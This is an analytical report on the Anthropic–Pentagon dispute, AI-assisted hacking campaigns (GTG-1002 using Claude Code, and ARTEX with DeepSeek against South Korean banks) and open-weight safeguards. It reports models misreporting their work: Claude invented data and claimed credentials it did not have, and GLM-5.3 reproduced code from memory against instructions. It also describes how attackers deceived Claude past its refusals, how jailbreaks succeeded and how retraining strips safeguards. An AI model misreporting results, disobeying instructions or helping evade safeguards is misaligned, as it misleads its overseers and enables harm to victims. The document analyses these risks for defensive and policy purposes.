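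It is much less clear that this danger had anything to do with the contract. The disputed prohibitions were terms of use, and deleting them would not have removed any refusals from Claude's weights. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, which is a more direct way to find unwanted refusals. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions would also fit the models of suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's clause.

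The majority's reasoning is easier to defend if a supplier's terms are a clue to how it will train its next model. A company that objects to a use on principle might train a later version to refuse it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's control of training and its theoretical ability to supply updates, even though the government no longer claimed that it could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Lin's account of updates is less alarming, since Anthropic has to train a replacement model and the Pentagon can test it before using it.

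The majority also relied on a dispute over a military operation. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, but not whether the concern was technical, legal or moral. Steptoe goes further than the record, describing Anthropic as having asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The Pentagon treated the question itself as a sign of hostility, but asking is one of the few ways a supplier can check whether a customer is keeping to its terms when it can't see how the customer uses its model.

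### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties filed a brief in support. According to MeriTalk, they argued that announcing the designation before completing the required review was a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

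The government has support too, from a think tank aligned with Trump that urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the administration argued that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

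Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision.

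### Veto or safeguard

The Pentagon has good reasons for its position. An army has to know that its tools will work, and a supplier may refuse permission just as its software may fail. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them for an exception to a prohibited use. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. There is also a democratic objection to letting a company decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

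These are good reasons to buy another model, but weaker reasons to penalise Anthropic for offering its own on limited terms, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would also apply to a logistics company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection. The former officials worried most about the lesson for AI developers, writing that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

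It is hard to say how much the designation will deter other companies. Anthropic told the courts that it had lost billions of dollars in business. But Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. In November the company went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A company of that size can afford to lose a $200 million agreement, but a start-up that depends on defence contracts can't, so it would have good reason to drop its limits before the Pentagon asked.

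Lin's ruling also lifted the most severe part of the penalty, the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The Pentagon can still remove Claude from its own systems and may be able to tell contractors to stop using it in their work for the department.

### Who took the work

Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. The companies had presumably accepted some form of the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth's memorandum required it in every AI contract. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI, and his description is not evidence of what the contract contains. Some OpenAI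 and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal may therefore have kept only Claude, not AI in general, out of fully autonomous weapons. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker. He also said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

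The government still wanted some of Anthropic's work. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive use. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American networks, kept using Anthropic's products despite the ban. It also describes tests of whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". This use did not necessarily breach Anthropic's limits, since its terms for the Pentagon had already allowed offensive cyber operations.

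In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software in their weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month they were told they could ignore the instruction for now. Steptoe noted in October that, even after winning in the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon had not published the formal exclusion order needed to apply the FASCSA ban broadly. Anthropic's bargaining power seems to have come from the usefulness of its models, and it may shrink as competitors catch up.

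### The June export controls

The government also imposed limits of its own. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department required it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched them off for all customers, presumably because it could not separate Americans from foreigners quickly enough. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models.

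The controls could take effect this quickly only because Anthropic hosted both models. In August the administration told leading developers that it would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems, but it exempted open models. One executive briefed on the policy objected that open models could be just as dangerous. The administration was therefore asking developers to accept checks on their customers' use of AI while rejecting a developer's limits on military use.

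### What Congress could change

If the Pentagon may use a model for any lawful purpose, Congress can narrow those uses by changing the law. The Pentagon could not escape a statutory ban on a particular weapon or form of surveillance by changing suppliers. Such a ban would also answer the objection that unelected executives are making military policy.

The annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, is the obvious place for such a rule. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes separate versions of the fiscal 2027 bill, one passed by the full House and the other by the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called for the bill to include "robust guardrails" to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations, in *Congress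 Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Negotiators were still working on the final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

The politics may soon change, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). But a new limit would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Much of the military's use of AI is also classified, so Congress would need access to those programmes to know whether the Pentagon was obeying the limit.

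## Hacking campaigns that used Claude, DeepSeek and ARTEX

Anthropic has far more control over its ordinary customers than it had over the Pentagon, because they use Claude as a hosted model. In 2025 it cut off hackers who, by its account, worked for the Chinese state, but only after they had broken into several organisations. A year later someone hacked South Korean financial firms using mainly a Chinese model and a free hacking tool, so Anthropic's control over Claude hardly mattered.

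### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of the first case. The company noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that they got into "a handful".

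The group used Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. A person chose the target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data, pausing for a person's approval before the most important steps, such as the break-in and the final choice of what to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It infers this from the volume and pace of the requests, which at their peak arrived several times a second, faster than anyone could type them. Anthropic gives no formula for the percentage, so it is less exact than it looks. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes, which would put the human share of the time at 3 or 4%. The 10 to 20% left for humans must include other work, perhaps planning and choosing targets.

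Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the hackers lied to it about their purpose. Such lies are hard for a model to detect because a bank's own security staff make many of the same requests as a thief. Anthropic eventually noticed the group because of its sustained activity. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them. It also alerted the authorities and affected organisations, and later improved its detection software.

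By then the hackers had stolen data, and Anthropic saw signs that they had passed their access to other teams for longer operations. Closing a Claude account does not remove a back door from a victim's network. The hackers also kept the software they had built around Claude and could presumably connect it to another company's model.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims, published none of the technical traces that other investigators could look for, and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It may have withheld these details for good reasons, such as protecting victims. The company also had a commercial interest in the story, since it argued that the abilities the hackers misused make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

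However, the account is more believable because it includes some unflattering details. The hackers tricked Claude with a false story. Claude also exaggerated its successes, sometimes inventing data or claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

A month later, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter raised a different objection, that attackers still needed specialised tools, human operators or some way of tricking the model. This fairly corrects the more excited descriptions of GTG-1002, whose human members chose the targets and approved the main steps. As a general statement about AI, however, it was soon out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were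 used to hack several banks*).

### What monitoring can catch

An operator uses filters to detect signs of misuse in customers' requests, and its investigators examine the suspicious accounts. This is difficult because hackers are rare among millions of users. Suppose that 100 of a million customers are hackers, and that a filter flags 90% of the hackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 hackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged account in twelve will belong to a hacker. An operator that closes every flagged account will lose honest customers, including the security professionals whose work looks most like hacking, but investigating first gives hackers time to continue their attacks.

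In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total number of bans was higher. They scored each account from 0 to 100 according to the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the possible harm. Claude itself graded one component of the score. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

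GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, although it would not have stood out by investigators' usual measures. It used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of hacking methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in how much of the operation it had handed over to Claude. Anthropic has since begun looking for that pattern. It also blocks some requests immediately on its most capable models, and security professionals can apply for permission to do riskier work.

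Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports some success with this approach. The company found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have the strictest safeguards. All the cyber cases in the report involved weaker models. The result is encouraging, but it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

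Some hackers did a great deal of damage before Anthropic stopped them. A Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A group of Chinese speakers, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but its members still knew about the flaws.

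Bans are also a weaker penalty than they seem because hackers can use other people's accounts. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month using only access stolen from the company's customers. To Anthropic, the activity appeared to come from those customers. Criminals now trade in such access, and resellers replace each stolen account when it stops working. Hackers still lose time and money when an account is banned.

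### The South Korean breaches

The second case began in late September 2026, when an attacker started breaking into South Korean financial firms. The main tool was ARTEX, which automates penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 had published it for free in July on GitHub, a software-sharing site. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one.

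Reports differ on how many firms were hit. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, gives at least five lenders, while Smalley gives at least seven institutions. A Reuters figure of nine, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, includes firms that the attacker may have targeted without success. The breaches exposed the personal data of about 68,000 people, including names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Nearly all of them were affected through two firms, with Shinhan Bank reporting about 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank 40,000, according to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The attacker got in through less prominent services, including one that brokers used to check on loan applications and one for employees' phones.

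The evidence points mostly to models other than Claude, although headlines gave Claude a large part in the breaches. The American security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, but in some sessions connected it to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic presumably never saw the requests in those sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that it is unclear which model powered the other sessions. The requests that CrowdStrike attributes to Claude itself include help finding buyers for the stolen data and writing a CV.

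CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, the model was hosted, and the reseller could have monitored the attacker or cut off access. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so no single operator controls access to it as Anthropic does with Claude. A customer who loses one seller can find another or run the model independently.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that the attacker's abilities were not particularly sophisticated but had proved effective. He also thought the campaign would probably have been impossible without AI, according to Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce*. This is one investigator's judgement, and the files he worked from do not show how much of the hacking the software did by itself. President Lee Jae Myung also said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with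 ease.

### Who was behind the breaches

CrowdStrike traced the attacks to servers where the attacker had left files publicly accessible. The files included records of Claude Code sessions, in one of which the user supplied personal details for a CV. These details pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, a province in southern China, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

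This lead is far from proof. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and it has not attributed the breaches to any known group, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The suspect reportedly denied involvement and said someone had stolen his identity. Logpresso, a security company in Seoul, linked one of the accounts to a Chinese group that floods websites with traffic for paying clients, but cautioned that links between accounts do not establish who did the hacking or that only one person was responsible (The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*).

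None of this suggests a state operation. The hackers asked where they could sell bank customers' data, which spies would have little reason to do. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that she was unfamiliar with the case and that Beijing opposed hacking, the expected answer whoever was responsible. South Korean police set up a team of 28 investigators, but they would need China's help to arrest anyone in Guangdong.

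They have done better with suspects at home. In a separate case, Seoul police arrested seven people accused of hacking about 90 South Korean organisations and stealing 8.2 million records, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The alleged ringleader had taught himself to hack and reportedly began using AI heavily in August 2026. The investigation started after a victim complained to the police, who caught all seven suspects within four months. The arrests did not require the police or the victims to control the software the suspects used. The police are still looking for accomplices and other victims.

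### State-linked groups and DeepSeek

Separate evidence indicates that hackers working for the Chinese state use DeepSeek, a model that Chinese military units have also requested in their tenders. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began giving AI routine tasks and using it to develop malicious software. Bloomberg published the finding on 25 August 2026, in an article carried by Deccan Chronicle as *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5's researchers could not always identify which model the groups used, but said that DeepSeek was popular with Chinese hackers because it performs well and they can customise it.

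TeamT5 is well placed to watch these groups because Taiwan is one of their main targets. But it compares their activity before and after they adopted AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of new orders, more staff or its own improved detection. It also counts failed attacks, and a group that attacks twice as many organisations but succeeds half as often has no more victims than before. The doubling is plausible, since AI can save a great deal of routine labour, but it is one firm's estimate. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) gives it some support. The company, which sells security software, saw China-aligned groups use generative AI to improve their attacks and build malware in the first half of 2026, and saw AI in more stages of the attacks it observed.

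Refusals by Western models may be one reason for DeepSeek's popularity. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a lone Chinese-speaking hacker who relied on DeepSeek and made only limited use of Western services. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, adds that the Western platforms had refused offensive tasks. If the summary is right, the refusals worked as intended but did not prevent the attacks.

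The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) similarly attributes ARTEX users' preference for DeepSeek to the model's ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards for this kind of work. Stricter safeguards might not change hackers' choice, because DeepSeek's price and ability would still attract them. Researchers have also tested in the laboratory whether such safeguards would survive in published weights.

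### After the makers withdraw a tool

On 8 October 2026, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings, ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, announced an end to public releases and removed the tool from GitHub. The developer said that ARTEX was only for authorised testing and denied any part in the attacks (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). Withdrawing it was responsible, but people who had already downloaded ARTEX could keep using and sharing it. By 13 November, the FBI was warning of copies, modified versions and a paid edition.

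State-linked groups were among ARTEX's users. CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used the tool against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and breached at least nine of the organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Juno News' *AI cyberattacks target banks worldwide* describes what appears to be the same campaign and dates its start to 17 October, nine days after the developer withdrew the tool. Also in October, hackers used ARTEX in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells backup services. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, another group aligned with China. The FBI says the attack exposed more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the security company Huntress has identified at least 162 that the hackers compromised.

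What remains after a withdrawal depends on what the maker still controls:

| What the hacker uses | Who can cut it off | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| An account for a hosted model | The operator | Access already gained to victims; the hacker's other software |
| Access stolen from a customer | The operator or the customer | Other stolen accounts |
| A published model, through a reseller | The reseller | Other resellers; downloaded weights |
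| A published model on the hacker's own machines | Nobody outside | Everything |
| A published hacking tool such as ARTEX | The developer can only stop new releases | Every existing copy |

Control over the account also lets a company see how its model is being used, which may matter more than the ban itself. Anthropic could warn GTG-1002's victims because it could see what the hackers were asking Claude to do. DeepSeek cannot see how its model is used on somebody else's computer, so the victim must notice the intrusion without help, and may have little time. The FBI reports that some hackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to obtaining high-level access in under three hours. By comparison, Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days.

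South Korean authorities are considering relaxing a rule that requires banks to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. The change would let banks use AI-based security tools, which could help them find intruders sooner, but it would also weaken a barrier that works against hackers whatever AI model they use.

### Why the known cases are an undercount

A case is recorded only if somebody notices both the attack and the use of AI. A victim may find an intruder in its network without learning whether a person or a model was directing the attack. Even TeamT5 could not always tell which model the state-linked groups were using. Anthropic can easily identify the model when it is Claude, but it cannot see what hackers do with other companies' models.

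The method of discovery also determines which hackers come to light. Heavy, sustained use gave GTG-1002 away, and the South Korean attacker left incriminating files on an open server. More patient or careful groups are harder to find, and a well-run intelligence service ought to be both, so the public record probably overrepresents amateurs relative to professionals.

The gap between actual and recorded use is likely to be largest for downloadable models. Suppose that hackers run 100 campaigns on hosted models and 100 on downloaded ones, and that investigators discover the use of AI in 50 of the first group and 5 of the second. The record would then contain ten times as many cases involving hosted models, despite equal use. Anthropic has published long reports on the misuse of Claude, which could make Claude look like the model hackers use most, even if most of them use something else.

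Some published numbers may be too high. The FBI cites researchers who found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November, and adds that there are probably many more behind firewalls. Some of these panels may belong to legitimate testers rather than criminals. Stolen access and shared servers can also make one group look like several. But the published numbers cover only activity that somebody has found, so they would miss a state that runs a downloaded model on its own machines against victims who never notice.

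## Whether safeguards survive in published model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the safeguards have to work on other people's computers, where the developer can't monitor use. Trained refusals have done badly under those conditions. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, but its main benefit is probably delay, and it can't stop a state that trains its own model.

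### Refusals and missing knowledge

Most refusals come from a late stage of training that changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights, so a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. Someone who retrains the model only has to remove the refusals, which takes far less data and compute than teaching it the skill did.

Government testers in Britain and the United States largely agree. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), noted in a July 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust those are. Even if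 a developer truthfully reports that its model resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying), that resistance only matters against users who don't alter the weights.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary work.

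If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the model has no hidden ability for a later user to uncover. The user has to find the missing material and train the model on it, and how hard that is depends on the subject. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is specialised, and most customers will never need it. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which is a large part of what customers pay for, so a model trained without any articles about malware could still work out how programs break.

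### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 with a warning about its hacking ability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. It first shared the model with selected partners and said only verified users would get the model's most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

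The delay was a real precaution, but Z.ai can restrict access to verified users only while it runs the model itself. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company then published the weights under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that, unlike Meta's licence for Llama, doesn't prohibit any particular use.

In October the security research company Irregular reported its tests of the unaltered official release of GLM-5.3. It used *CyScenarioBench*, a set of simulated attacks with several dependent stages, which it built because tests of isolated skills miss much of what makes a real campaign difficult. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model attempted 13 scenarios, refused none and completed three at least once. In those three it moved from one compromised application to internal services,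 worked across several machines and extracted the target data. Irregular had never recorded a better result from an open-weight model.

Succeeding "at least once" is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The measure is more reasonable for hacking, because a hacker can try again or move to another target, although failed attempts on a real network may alert its owner.

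Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, did much better. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve, though Irregular did not give every model the same tests. But open-weight models are improving quickly. None had finished any of Irregular's scenarios until August, when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so.

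Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. The model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so this kind of test may overstate its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after researchers told it not to. This should worry hostile users too, because a military unit can't count on an instruction to keep its hacking software out of certain networks.

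### How close to Mythos

Researchers at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to selected defenders in April. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and asks it to build exploits, or working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the attempts were independent, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview is better.

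These results do not show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same benchmark in July, and the leading models ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious result, in an average of 20 of 41 tasks. Either those models were stronger than Mythos Preview or the two institutes tested them under more favourable conditions. In both cases, 14% is a poor guide to what closed models can do.

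The other results suggest that GLM-5.3 is a clear advance on earlier open models. On a harder Anthropic benchmark, it took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Working with researchers, it also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

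The safeguards also did badly in Anthropic's simulated tests, where simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also altered a copy of the model to weaken its refusals, and the copy kept most of its normal abilities. The original model did refuse openly harmful requests, as Realtid notes, so Z.ai had trained in some resistance, but it did not trigger in any of Irregular's scenarios.

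Fasano and colleagues add that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison favours Anthropic, which was judging its own product and sells hosted models in competition with Z.ai. Still, AISI and CAISI, which do not sell models, reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, finding that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

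In an independent estimate, CAISI's parent body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems and called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The estimate fits the Anthropic comparison, since Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August.

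### Training against tampering

Researchers have tried to build refusals that outlast retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), rehearsed the attack while they were still training the model. Their program repeatedly simulated someone retraining the model for harmful purposes, then adjusted the original weights so that the retraining would achieve less. In simplified form, it looked for the weights θ that minimise

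$$L(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \text{average over attacks } a \text{ of } H(a(\theta))$$

Here *L* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *a*(θ) is the weights after attack *a*, *H* is the model's harmful ability after that attack, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that held through hundreds of retraining steps, whereas earlier ones had failed almost immediately.

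The training is weak because it averages over the attacks its developer thought to simulate, and a real attacker can choose another. Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that fairly small changes to the tests could make such defences fail. They warned that it is easy to mistake a safeguard that survived a particular set of attacks for a durable one.

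### Leaving the knowledge out

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million word fragments of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

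This is a much better result than anyone has obtained with refusals, but the attack was small by a government's standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per word fragment, so the attack required 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. An AI chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours. A state could use thousands of times as much computation. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if given it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects less when the material is easy to find elsewhere.

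Moonshot has since tried filtering on a far larger model, targeting hacking instead of biology. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-weight class, the company said it had removed cyber-related data but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that such material had been in both the training text and the exercises used for reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and rewards the good ones. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026.

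The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. Training the second version was the right way to measure the precautions' effect, which looks real but modest. The filtered model missed twice as many points (19.0 against 9.5) but kept about nine-tenths of the other version's score. It also still beat its predecessor, so anyone who downloads it gets a better hacking model than the last one Moonshot published.

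Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures, and it is hard to tell how many of the points represent working attacks. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% by partly completing many tasks, but it never ran its own code on the target. A test on which the unfiltered model already scores 90.5% may also be too easy to show the full effect of filtering. Once the weights are public, the most important question is how quickly someone could train the missing skills back in. O'Brien and colleagues measured this for biology, but Moonshot's figures cover only the model as Moonshot built it.

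### Assuming that the safeguards fail

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that their safeguards would not hold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes how the company's researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. The biology version might have added slightly to what other open-weight models already offered, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

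This is a sensible test for a company about to publish its weights, because it measures what an attacker would end up with. But the result depends on the skill and resources of the people playing the attacker. OpenAI's researchers had more skill and compute than most criminals, though a government might have classified data that they lacked. The result also becomes outdated quickly, because users can keep combining the published weights with new tools and training methods for years.

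A second difficulty is the comparison with models that are already public. If each developer may add a little to what is freely available, the additions can become large after a dozen careful releases. Moonshot's stated aim is looser still. It says it wants to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but that frontier includes closed models such as Astra, so an open-weight model could match Astra and still meet the standard.

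### What a capable state can do anyway

None of these protections would hold against an actor with enough data, skill and compute. Such an actor can collect the material the developer filtered out and train the model on it, though this takes more work than undoing refusals. It can also build its own model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A government that can commission a model from a company like Z.ai doesn't need to defeat Moonshot's filtering, because it can ask for an unfiltered version, such as the one Moonshot evidently had for testing.

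Safeguards in published weights therefore do most to hold back people who depend on models others publish, such as the hacker who relied mainly on a DeepSeek model to attack South Korean financial firms. Some governments also depend on published models. A poor country's intelligence service may have a few good programmers but no prospect of training a model of this size, and if the weights were filtered, restoring what was removed would be expensive.

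### What defenders can repair in four to seven months

Even a safeguard that eventually fails may be worth having if defenders use the delay. How long they have depends on how soon open-weight models match closed ones. To test this, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated networks, including one of about 20 machines where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

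| Open-weight model | AISI's test | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
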